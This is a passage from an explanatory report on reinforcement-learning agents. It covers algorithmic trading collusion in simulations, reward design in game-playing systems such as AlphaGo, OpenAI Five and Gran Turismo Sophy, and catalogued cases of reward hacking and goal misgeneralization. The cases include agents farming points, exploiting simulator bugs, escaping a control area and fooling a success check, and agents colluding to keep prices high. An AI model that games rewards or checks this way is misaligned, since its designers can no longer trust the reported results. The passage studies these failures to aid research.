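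With a lot of random trading, or few investors who ignore news, past prices reveal too little for threats to work. The agents still traded cautiously, because of a shared bias in how they learned. Suppose aggressive trading earns 5 on average, with large swings, and cautious trading earns a steady 4. After a run of bad luck, an agent may estimate the aggressive option at 3 and stop using it, so the estimate never recovers. After a run of good luck, it may estimate 7, but it keeps using the option and the estimate falls back towards 5. Only the underestimates last, and aggressive trading is more prone to them because its profits vary more.

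Each agent could now earn more by trading aggressively, but neither discovers this, and each profits from the other's caution. When Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade aggressively for a period, the other did not react. They call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". Calvano and colleagues would probably not call it collusion, since they require a scheme of rewards and punishments.

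Under either mechanism, more collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. More random trading weakened collusion based on threats but strengthened the learning bias. A rule that hid past prices from agents might therefore stop collusion based on threats without affecting the learning bias.

### Would real trading agents collude?

The agents in these experiments took a very long time to settle into stable behaviour. Calvano and colleagues' agents typically needed about 850,000 periods, or 97 years if firms changed prices every hour. Dou and colleagues' agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods, or about three to 8,500 years at one period per second of US stock-exchange trading hours. Calvano and colleagues respond that prices began to rise long before learning was complete, though they regard the time scale as an open issue. Dou and colleagues point out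 that hedge funds often train agents in simulators before using them. Speed is less of an obstacle in simulation, since Dou and colleagues ran a full experiment of 1,000 sessions in at most six hours on a large computing cluster.

Training in a simulator answers the objection about time, but firms might train their agents separately, whereas the agents in both studies learned together. Calvano and colleagues found that the exact strategies depended on the history of each pair, so separately trained agents might make threats that the other firm's agent had never learned to respond to. The learning bias does not depend on this kind of coordination, so it may be more likely to persist after separate training.

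The agents were also very simple. They stored values in tables, which is practical only for small problems, and a better algorithm might correct the bias or exploit a rival that has it. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would quickly drop an algorithm that performed badly, but their own agents were close to optimal once trained, typically losing only a fraction of a percent compared with the best response to their rival. Dou and colleagues found that collusion based on threats was stronger when speculators could observe a longer history, so greater sophistication does not necessarily restore competition.

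All the speculators in Dou and colleagues' main experiments used the same algorithm with the same settings. In an earlier version of the paper, they say this helps collusion but isn't necessary for it. They also suggest that firms would avoid adopting better algorithms, because rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. This argument is weak, because a firm that could gain by upgrading first faces the same temptation as trader A in the example.

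Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. Profits must exceed the competitive level, and each trader must be able to gain for one period, at the others' expense, by deviating from the collusive strategy. Brown's objection matters for legal blame, but it does not affect whether other investors lose money. Dou and colleagues' paper was still in peer review in July 2025, and the *American Economic Review* had asked them to revise and resubmit it.

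Byrd, Mizuta, and Dou and colleagues all used simulated markets, so none of them documents a live case. Real cases would also be hard to identify because, as Calvano and colleagues note, collusion is difficult to detect from market outcomes and firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works. Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), remarked that high-frequency trading machines were already cooperating without human input, but they cite no specific case to support this.

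### Intent and liability

Laws written for human traders often depend on intent. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, says in guidance that reckless trading is not spoofing. Byrd, citing a 2021 fact sheet, infers that inadvertent spoofing by a trading agent may not be a violation. Mizuta cites the legal scholar Scopino, who similarly argues that people who build a trading system without meaning to manipulate the market may not be responsible if the system does so. A firm that had seen its agent spoof in a simulator and used it anyway would presumably find it harder to claim that the spoofing was unintended.

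Collusion raises a similar problem. The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, applies to financial markets, but enforcement focuses on communication or evidence of shared intent. In their July 2025 paper, Dou and colleagues conclude that current law leaves collusion between trading agents largely unaddressed. They report that the SEC has warned about such collusion. In an article on competition policy, Calvano and colleagues call algorithmic collusion a real risk whose seriousness is still difficult to assess.

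Mizuta suggests making builders responsible for preventing manipulation, whether or not they intended it. Byrd proposes that regulators recommend or require several detectors of unwanted behaviour during training. For collusion based on threats, an auditor could copy the researchers' test by forcing one agent to deviate from the collusive strategy and watching how the others respond. This test would miss collusion caused by learning bias, because those agents do not respond to deviations. The auditor would instead have to estimate how aggressively the traders would have behaved under competition, which is much harder outside a simulator.

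## Training agents to win games

A game's rules decide who won, so designers can reward an agent for exactly that. But the designers of most well-known game-playing agents rewarded something besides winning, sometimes because wins were too rare to learn from and sometimes because they also cared about how the agent won.

### Atari and reward clipping

Mnih and colleagues built the deep Q-network, or DQN, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the value of each action from the screen image. They wanted one set of training parameters to work for many games on the Atari 2600, an early home console. The natural reward is the increase in the game's score, but high scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). A learning rate that suits Surround would therefore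 be useless in Video Pinball.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) used *reward clipping*, which turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative reward into −1, and left zeros alone. The paper warned that this could hurt performance, because the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. The better-known 2015 version of DQN also limited rewards to between −1 and 1.

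In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is worth 10 points and a ghost can be worth 1,600, but clipping reduces each reward to 1. If the agent has time either to eat two dots or to catch one such ghost, the dots earn twice the clipped reward, even though the ghost is worth 80 times as much in the game. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that clipping makes the agent optimise the frequency of rewards instead of their sum. They consider this a good rule of thumb for Atari but not for other tasks. The clipped reward is a misweighted proxy for the game score, which the designers chose on purpose because it made learning easier.

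Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a replacement called Pop-Art, which leaves the reward alone and rescales the numbers the network has to predict, so that they have an average of about 0 and a variance of about 1. Whenever the scale changes, the algorithm adjusts the network's last layer to keep its predictions the same in the original units. A later method, by Pohlen and colleagues, compresses the action values with a function close to a square root:

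$$h(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\right) + \varepsilon z$$

If we ignore the small last term, a value of 10 becomes 2.3 and a value of 1,600 becomes 39, so the ghost still counts for far more than the dot. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this transformation as the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards, and lists the record-setting Agent57 among the systems that used it.

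### AlphaGo and the win-or-lose reward

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had a simpler reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. If the agent wins with probability $p$, its expected return is

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

The agent can therefore raise its return only by raising its chance of winning. The size of the win never enters the calculation, as these invented choices show:

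| Situation | Possible results | Average margin | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, safe move | 95% win by 2 points, 5% loss by 2 | +1.8 | 0.90 |
| Ahead, ambitious move | 80% win by 20, 20% loss by 5 | +15 | 0.60 |
| Behind, safe move | 2% win by 1, 98% loss by 3 | −2.9 | −0.96 |
| Behind, gamble | 10% win by 5, 90% loss by 40 | −35.5 | −0.80 |

An agent rewarded only for winning prefers a sure narrow win to a probable large one, and when it is losing, it will risk a heavy defeat for a slightly better chance of winning. A reward based on the margin would reverse both choices. Neither habit is a fault if the designers only want the agent to win, but they might still want it to build a larger lead in case it has misjudged its chances.

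A reward this sparse is usually hard to learn from. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game, and if every game earns −1, no move looks better than any other. *Self-play* solves this by making the agent play against copies of itself. The copies are as strong as the agent, so it wins about half its games however weak it is, and its opponents improve as it improves. Go also suits this method because the program can use the rules to search ahead through possible replies.

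AlphaGo started by imitating human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone. David Silver, who led the work, said in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that over 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own. In an earlier match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Move 37, placing a stone on the fifth line, where players learn to use only the third or fourth. Some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. The reward for winning left AlphaGo free to find that move, which a bonus for playing like an expert would have discouraged.

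### OpenAI Five's shaped reward

Dota 2 is a much longer game. Two teams of five players each control a "hero", gather gold and experience, and try to destroy a building called the ancient in the other team's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a typical game at about 20,000 decisions, compared with roughly 150 moves in Go. They trained OpenAI Five with PPO, mostly by self-play, and added rewards for events that players generally agree are good. These are some of them:

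| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero that gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero that kills |

The designers subtracted 0.6 from the reward for each kill. A kill also brings gold and experience, which earn a lot of reward, and the penalty keeps the total from getting too high.

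A barracks is worth more than victory in this table, so the agent might seem to have a reason to put off winning and collect other rewards. Berner and colleagues modelled the rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but they say its guarantee does not apply. For instance, a hero keeps the reward for gold even if it later loses the gold. Several other features of the reward tied it more closely to winning.

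One was a zero-sum adjustment, which subtracts the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward. If every hero gains 1,000 gold, each earns a reward of 6 and then loses 6. A team therefore gains reward only by getting ahead, so two copies of the agent can't both benefit from a long, peaceful game.

The designers also multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by $0.6^{T/10}$, where $T$ is the number of minutes played. Heroes grow so powerful that late events would otherwise have outweighed early ones in training. This also makes winning relatively more valuable as the game goes on. At 40 minutes, a barracks is worth about 0.8 and the win is still worth 5.

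A third formula dealt with teamwork. If a hero's own reward is $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

The number $\tau$, which Berner and colleagues call *team spirit*, runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a hero dies so that a teammate can collect 500 gold, and the only rewards are −1 for the death and 3 for the gold. With $\tau = 0$, the hero that died receives −1 and learns to avoid such sacrifices. With $\tau = 1$, all five heroes receive the team average, $(3-1)/5 = 0.4$. The designers ultimately wanted a team spirit of 1, but they found that a lower value early in training gave each hero a clearer signal about its own actions.

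Berner and colleagues tested whether the extra rewards were necessary in a small experiment that rewarded only the result and lengthened the agent's horizon from three minutes to an hour. The agent still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, which surprised them, but it needed far more experience than with the shaped reward. It was weaker in the opening and good at coordinating late fights. The longer horizon matters because, with a horizon of three minutes, a win half an hour away has a weight of about 0.00005. Early in a game, the agent with the shaped reward was therefore learning almost entirely from gold, towers and the like.

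In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games. People abandoned 3,140 of those games, often because they were losing, but the win rate is still about 99% when those games are excluded. The agent played a restricted version of Dota 2 with 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written rules chose its purchases. Because the matches counted only wins, the results show that the shaped reward was good enough to train a winning agent, though different reward weights might have done as well with less training.

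### AlphaStar and human build orders

In StarCraft II, where players build armies and fight for control of a map, a strategy may depend on constructing the right buildings in the right order many minutes before the decisive battle. Random exploration will hardly ever produce such a sequence, so DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate nearly one million human games, as Scientific American reported. During reinforcement learning, its policy was also given a summary of a strategy from a human game, such as a *build order*, the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

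The agent's main reward was for the result of the game. DeepMind added rewards for staying close to a human build order, which kept the agent practising a wide range of openings instead of settling on one. These extra rewards could have taught the agent to copy people at the expense of winning. To limit that risk, DeepMind turned on each extra reward at random, only part of the time, and drew the build orders from many different games.

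AlphaStar also trained against a league of different versions of itself. StarCraft has no single best strategy, so an agent that plays only its latest copy may learn to beat that copy and lose the ability to counter older tactics. DeepMind (2019) reported that the final system ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official server and reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races.

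### Gran Turismo Sophy

Gran Turismo Sophy is a racing agent that Sony AI developed for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. Its designers wanted it to beat the best human drivers without forcing them off the road. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) trained it on 10 to 20 consoles with an off-policy algorithm. The agent chose how to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake ten times a second.

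The main reward was progress, measured in metres along the centre line of the track since the last decision. Sophy received this reward at every step and could not easily earn it by driving in circles, but could earn it by cutting corners. It therefore earned no progress reward while off the track, and usually received a penalty equal to the time spent off it multiplied by the square of its speed. It received a similar penalty for hitting a wall. On one track, removing the off-track penalty reduced the share of laps within the boundaries from 98% to 90% and made the laps about 0.6 seconds slower, so the penalty seems to have helped Sophy learn to drive fast as well as stay on the track.

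With these rewards, Sophy was faster than 95% of a large sample of human players within a day or two, and it kept improving for at least nine more days. In July 2021 it beat three top drivers in time trials, each on a different track, by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds a lap.

In races against other cars, Sophy learned to follow the car in front if it was fast enough, because following earned plenty of progress reward without the risk of a crash. Wurman and colleagues added a reward for gaining ground on nearby opponents and an equal penalty for losing ground to them. Without the penalty, an agent could have earned the reward repeatedly by dropping behind and overtaking the same car, the same fault that made the bicycle agent ride in circles.

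### Sportsmanship without timidity

Racing has stewards, human judges who watch incidents and decide who was to blame. Sophy could detect contact with another car but not whose fault it was. Sony AI tried several penalties, which it describes in *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022):

| Penalty | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| For any collision | Sometimes braked near other cars or gave way to them |
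| Very large, for any collision | Pulled over, let everyone pass, then drove alone |
| Only for collisions that hand-written rules blamed on the agent | Found kinds of contact that the rules missed, and pushed cars aside |
| Small for any collision, larger for serious ones | Raced competitively with fewer bad collisions |

The designers had too few labelled examples to train a model to assign blame, so they wrote the rules by hand. About a week before the first public event, testers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, warned that the stewards would throw these agents out for poor sportsmanship. The team switched to the last option in the table, a small penalty for any contact. This left no loopholes, but it sometimes punished Sophy for an opponent's mistake. The team also added a penalty for rear-end collisions, proportional to the square of the difference in speed, and, on the fastest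 track, a penalty for other contact that Sophy had probably caused.

A penalty for any collision made the early agents timid, but later it no longer had that effect. Sony AI says this was because Sophy had become better at driving close to other cars and practised against better opponents. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions. Those that trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from all other cars, presumably because being near one usually ended in a crash. The same reward can therefore produce aggressive or timid driving, depending on the opponents an agent trains against.

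Ordinary self-play didn't work well here either. A human driver may brake a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would, and an agent that has raced only copies of itself will run into the back of the car. Wurman and colleagues trained Sophy against a mixture of earlier agents and built-in drivers, and set up practice situations that rarely arise by chance, such as overtaking in another car's slipstream.

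The team also used human judgement where the reward was not enough. It saved thousands of policies during training, filtered them with automatic tests, and had a committee choose the most competitive and best-behaved ones. Test drivers then raced against the finalists. The team started the race at Sarthe, the Le Mans circuit, with a policy that behaved well in a crowd and switched to a more competitive one after 2,100 metres.

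### Sophy against champions and in the shops

Four Sophy cars raced four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers in July 2021 and lost by 86 points to 70. They won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. Between the two events, the team enlarged the network and changed the training, the opponents and some of the rewards, so the effect of the rewards can't be isolated from these results. In a separate test, Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision penalty. The agents became notably more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers judged them much too unsportsmanlike. The final agent still received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe in October, while the humans received one.

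Sophy still made strategic mistakes. It overtook at the first opportunity, sometimes with enough of the straight left for its opponent to pass it again. The discount factor may be part of the cause. At 0.9896 per decision, it gives an event 30 seconds away a weight of only about 4%, so losing a place later reduces the agent's return only slightly.

The agent had advantages over people, including exact data on nearby cars and a reaction time of about 30 milliseconds or less. Wurman and colleagues retrained it with delays of up to 250 milliseconds, roughly a professional athlete's reaction time, and it still set superhuman lap times. They did not report testing these delays in races against other cars.

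Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes the agent's later development. Players of Gran Turismo 7 could race it on four circuits from February 2023, and version 2.0 became a permanent part of the game that November, with more than 340 cars. Version 3.0 came out in December 2025 as part of a paid add-on. By then the team's aim had changed. Wurman said they wanted a race that was fun and achievable for beginners and experts alike, which an agent that always wins would not provide.

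The same account describes newer research on Sophy, including a system that uses a language model to write the reward code from an instruction, for example to drive fast, stay on the track and avoid collisions. Sony AI reports that the resulting agents are competitive with Sophy. If the method works elsewhere, it would save designers much of the work of tuning reward weights, but someone would still have to watch the agents race and decide whether they behaved acceptably.

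### Learned world models and language models

All of these agents practised in the game itself, but others practise in a *learned world model*, a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe next and what reward it will get. The agent can then try out long sequences of actions without running the game. DreamerV3, one such agent, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. It earned a point for each of twelve milestones, but only once per episode, so it gained nothing by repeating an easy one. In 2025 its successor, Dreamer 4, learned the same task from recordings of play, practising only inside its world model. Using a world model greatly reduces the play an agent needs, but it adds a possible source of error, because the agent maximises predicted rewards and the predictions may be wrong.

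Reinforcement learning can also train language models to play games, with text as the action and the game's result as the reward. In the 2025 SPIRAL project, a language model played against itself at tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a negotiation game. The method is essentially AlphaGo Zero's self-play with a win-or-lose reward, except that the model starts with what it has learned from text.

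A language model that plays a game well has not necessarily trained on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed, but finishing a game is no evidence of reinforcement learning in it. The same caution applies to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to work out for themselves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for OpenAI's newest model with two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the game:

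| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With the adapter and at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

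ARC Prize tested a finished general-purpose model and describes no training on the games, so the scores do not show game-specific training or what part reinforcement learning in similar games may have played. The games and the model are the same in each column, so the large gap between the columns comes from how much the model can remember. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison, 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed an adapter score with a Standard one.

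## How game-playing agents exploit scores and simulators

Designers can watch a game-playing agent, so they can often see when it earns a high reward in a way they did not want. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts, many from games, of AI systems surprising the researchers who worked on them. Sixteen were new and came from the researchers themselves, and the others came from papers, interviews and blog posts.

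Designers usually fix a flawed reward by changing what earns points, and a flawed simulator by removing a bug or adding a rule they had taken for granted, though Dharna and colleagues describe the boundary between the two kinds of flaw as fuzzy.

### Scores that rise without a win

The boat-racing agent mentioned earlier played CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for racing agents and used the score as the reward, assuming that a high-scoring agent would also finish the race.

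The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing. It drove in a large circle, timed to knock the targets over just as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players, so the score was a misleading measure of how well it raced.

Dharna and colleagues think that the agent would probably not have gone in circles if the targets had been in slightly different places or the track had had no lagoon. A reward function can therefore work on one course and fail on another, so designers have to check it on each one.

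OpenAI does not report testing a fix. It suggests having the agent imitate people, who nearly all try to finish, or having people rate its play. It also suggests inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games, but warns that this could teach the agent the wrong lesson. An agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving it as minor even when the stakes are much higher.

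Agents can exploit human ratings too. In a 2017 project, people compared video clips of a robot hand and chose the one in which it came closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. The team fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

A problem similar to the boat race arose in StarCraft II. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, set up small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side and the game's built-in AI controls the other. The aim is to win as many battles as possible. Designers can give a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, but *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as prohibitively hard to learn from in most battles. The default reward therefore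 also gives points for damage dealt and kills. *Shapley Machine* (2025) lists 10 points for each kill, 200 for winning and a reward proportional to damage dealt, with the total then scaled to a maximum of 20.

In StarCraft, units of the Protoss race have shields that absorb damage before the units lose health. The shields grow back if a unit isn't attacked for a while, and the agents' reward counted damage to shields as well as to health. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have killed, let the shields recover, and then damage the shields again.

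For example, suppose an agent earns 1 point of reward for each point of damage, and the only enemy has 100 points of health and a 50-point shield that regrows. Killing the enemy straight away earns 150 for the damage, 10 for the kill and 200 for the win. Letting the shield regrow and destroying it again five times earns another 250, which is more than the bonus for winning. If there is still time to kill the enemy afterwards, the agent gets both.

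Dharna and colleagues say that the designers patched this exploit but do not describe the patch. One possible fix is to subtract points when a shield grows back, so that a full cycle earns nothing. The Gran Turismo team used the same idea when it penalised Sophy for losing ground to opponents.

The shaped reward was still useful. In *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, agents in these battles learned techniques that professional players use, such as concentrating fire on one enemy and withdrawing damaged units.

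In NetHack, a game from 1987, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a randomly generated dungeon and return to the surface. Success is easy to recognise, but agents hardly ever achieve it, so researchers usually reward the game's score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends.

In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters there. Dharna and colleagues report no fix for this, and it is hard to think of an easy one. Giving more points for depth, for example, might teach an agent to rush downstairs and die.

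### Rewards for seeing something new

When the real goal is far away, some designers reward novelty to keep the agent exploring. In Pokémon Red, an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it beats a gym leader and earns a badge. Peter Whidden, who trained an agent to play the game, stored shrunken copies of the screens it had seen. If the current screen was not similar enough to any of them, his program rewarded the agent and stored a copy of the new screen.

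At first this worked well. The agent quickly left the starting room and went outdoors, but then it stayed in one part of the first town. Whidden found that this area had animated water, flowers and characters walking about. Their changing combinations kept producing screens that counted as new, and watching them was easier than travelling to the next town.

There can be very many such screens. If five moving objects could each appear in eight ways, a single spot would have $8^5 = 32{,}768$ combinations.

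Whidden raised the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to earn a reward. The animations then no longer earned rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. This worked because the animations changed the picture less than a new place did. No threshold could separate a new place from a distraction that changed the picture just as much.

Researchers call this the *noisy TV* problem, because a television showing random static would hold such an agent's attention indefinitely. Dharna and colleagues consider giving the agent a description of the scene instead of the raw picture, which would include the presence of flowers but not their exact shape. They warn that the agent might then find another endless source of novelty in the descriptions. Dropping novelty rewards is not an obvious solution either, because they expect agents to need some form of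 curiosity to solve hard exploration problems.

### Bugs and gaps in the simulator

Rewarding exactly the right result can still go wrong if the simulator allows an unintended way to achieve it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. They rewarded one team for staying hidden and the other for finding it.

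In early versions, the playground had no edges. The hiders used their head start to pick up a wall, then won every time by running backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for going outside it.

The teams then developed the kind of strategies the researchers had hoped for. Hiders blocked doorways with boxes and locked them in place, and seekers learned to use ramps to climb over walls. But the agents also found errors in the simulator's physics. A seeker could stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the outer wall and out of the seekers' reach.

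The reward was correct in these cases, since a seeker surfing on a box did find the hiders. The researchers objected to the method because they wanted strategies a person might use.

In the StarCraft battles, agents found a way to win without learning to play. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the project, recalled that in the first experiments without reward shaping, the reward was going up and the team thought training was going well. When they looked at the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. Outside it, the software handed the units back to StarCraft's built-in AI, which was good at fighting.

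The team fixed this by preventing the built-in AI from taking over when agents crossed the boundary. They could instead have penalised the agents for leaving, but the penalty would have had to be large enough to outweigh the extra wins. A sparse reward, given only for the result, avoids the shield exploit but does not distinguish between fighting done by the agents and fighting done by the built-in AI.

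A learned world model, such as the one Dreamer 4 was trained in, can contain errors that its designers did not program. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained such a model on Doom, a game in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. One neural network compressed each frame into a short code, and another predicted what would happen next. Ha and Schmidhuber then used an evolutionary algorithm to find a small policy that scored well in the predicted game.

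In some runs of the first experiments, the agent moved in ways that stopped the monsters from firing at all. If a fireball began to form, the agent moved to make it vanish, which no player can do in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber gave two reasons for the problem. The policy could read the predicting network's internal state, which is like letting a player see the game engine's memory. It could also steer towards situations unlike the network's training data, where the predictions were wrong. Testing the policy in the real game exposes the problem. Designers could then retrain the network on more data from the situations the policy exploited, but a new policy might find a different error.

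### Agents that start with human knowledge

Two accounts in the collection give mixed evidence on whether an agent with some knowledge of how people play is less likely to use such tricks.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a Minecraft agent to imitate people before training it with reinforcement learning. Online videos do not show which keys the players pressed, so the researchers trained a network on a small set of labelled recordings to infer the action between two frames. They used this network to label a huge collection of videos, then trained the agent to copy the inferred actions. In the reinforcement learning stage, they rewarded the agent for obtaining items on the way to harder goals, such as obtaining a diamond.

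The agent found a glitch in the recipe book. If the agent clicked on an item and closed the inventory at the right moment, the item appeared in the inventory without having been made. The agent could not use the item, but the reward function counted it. The agent earned the reward for a crafting table without having one, so it could not make a wooden pickaxe, one of the simplest tools in the game.

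The glitch did not appear when the researchers started from a version of the agent that had trained only on the first few minutes of human games, when players constantly make tables and simple tools. The researchers suspect that this agent could already perform the basic steps well enough to avoid the glitch. A more direct fix would be to reward crafted items only when the game records a crafting event, which the glitch does not trigger.

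Unlike circling in CoastRunners, the Minecraft trick earned less than the best policy, even under the faulty reward. An agent that knows how to make real tools can go on to earn much more, so it would lose reward by going back to the trick. The agent stayed with the trick because it had not learned the better alternative.

The other case comes from NetHack, where Martin Klissarov and colleagues used a language model to judge what looked like progress, then used those judgments to train a *reward model*, a network that scores game states. They trained an agent on these scores and tested whether it could reach the Oracle, a character several levels down. It succeeded 40% of the time, while earlier methods had often failed.

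The researchers examined the agent's games and found that it never went down to look for the Oracle. It stayed on the first level, hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. In NetHack this causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen appear as a different random monster at each step. Often, a monster beside the agent eventually looked like the Oracle. The success check used only the displayed symbol, so it recorded a success.

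This trick is fairly reliable if the agent waits long enough. In a simplified version with 300 equally likely appearances, an agent that stood beside one monster for 300 steps would have about a 63% chance of seeing the Oracle.

The agent exploited a flaw in the success check, not the language model's scores. Checking the monster's true identity would remove the flaw. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers speculate that the language model's guidance helped the agent explore more widely and discover rarer parts of the game.

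Dharna and colleagues conclude that pretrained models can "supercharge" reward hacking. The NetHack case fits that view, though the explanation for that case is a guess. The Minecraft case fits it less well, because changing which human games the agent imitated fixed the problem.

### Repairs and what they uncovered

In several of these cases, the reward showed no sign of a problem. Foerster's team saw the reward rise as expected, and Klissarov's team had what looked like a record result. Both teams found the exploits by looking at what their agents did, which is easy when an agent's whole environment fits on a screen.

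The reported repairs were also narrow. Whidden changed one threshold, the StarCraft team changed what happened at a boundary, and the hide-and-seek team enclosed the play area. Each change blocked a known exploit but did not make the agent less likely to exploit another flaw. A narrow repair can be enough for a game, where a new failure only means another round of training.

Hide-and-seek is the clearest case of agents finding new exploits after an earlier one was fixed. At first the hiders could run away forever, so they always won and nothing the seekers tried earned them a reward. Enclosing the playground restored the contest, and the teams kept improving for long enough to discover box surfing and to push ramps through walls. The physics errors behind these exploits already existed, but enclosing the playground gave the agents a reason to find them.

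The order of events in StarCraft is less clear. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents learned to leave the control area after the designers had patched the shield exploit. Foerster, in the same collection, writes that this behaviour appeared in the first experiments without reward shaping, whereas the shield exploit depended on a shaped reward. The two problems may have arisen in separate experiments, so this is weak evidence that patching the shield exploit led the agents to leave the area.

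### How common such exploits are

Dharna and colleagues asked other researchers for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and also approached people they thought might have one. Nobody counted the agents that learned what their designers intended, so the collection cannot show how often agents exploit a reward or a simulator. It gives little support to Dharna and colleagues' claim that unexpected behaviour is commonplace.

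However, a collection like this leaves out exploits that nobody noticed. An agent that circles in a lagoon is easy to spot, but one that gains a few extra points from a small timing error might pass for a good player.

The accounts are stronger evidence that such behaviour can happen, and that it does not depend on one unusual algorithm. Ha and Schmidhuber used evolution rather than reinforcement learning. In two other experiments, reinforcement learning led a simulated humanoid to slide along on its hips, and an evolutionary algorithm led a six-legged robot to flip upside down, so that both travelled with almost no use of their feet.

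Many of the accounts are also recollections, some of them years old. The disagreement about StarCraft shows that details can be unreliable even when they come from the people involved.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

The coin-collecting agent described earlier, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, had a sound reward and simulator. Its failure differs from reward hacking, though the two are easy to confuse, because an agent that runs past the coin scores badly. The CoastRunners agent scored very well on the reward it had trained on.

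Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents to play the game CoinRun for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. In these levels, a coin worth 10 points was beside a wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents collected it somewhat more often than they would have bumped into an invisible one, so the coin still had some influence on their behaviour.

An agent that runs to the end could be heading for the wall or simply moving right. To find out which, the researchers made a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going every time. PPO's critic, the network that estimates future reward, trained on the same correct reward as the policy network but learned a different wrong goal. It gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

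Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other tasks:

| Task | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Agent went to the upper right corner |
| Reach a yellow line in a maze | One yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

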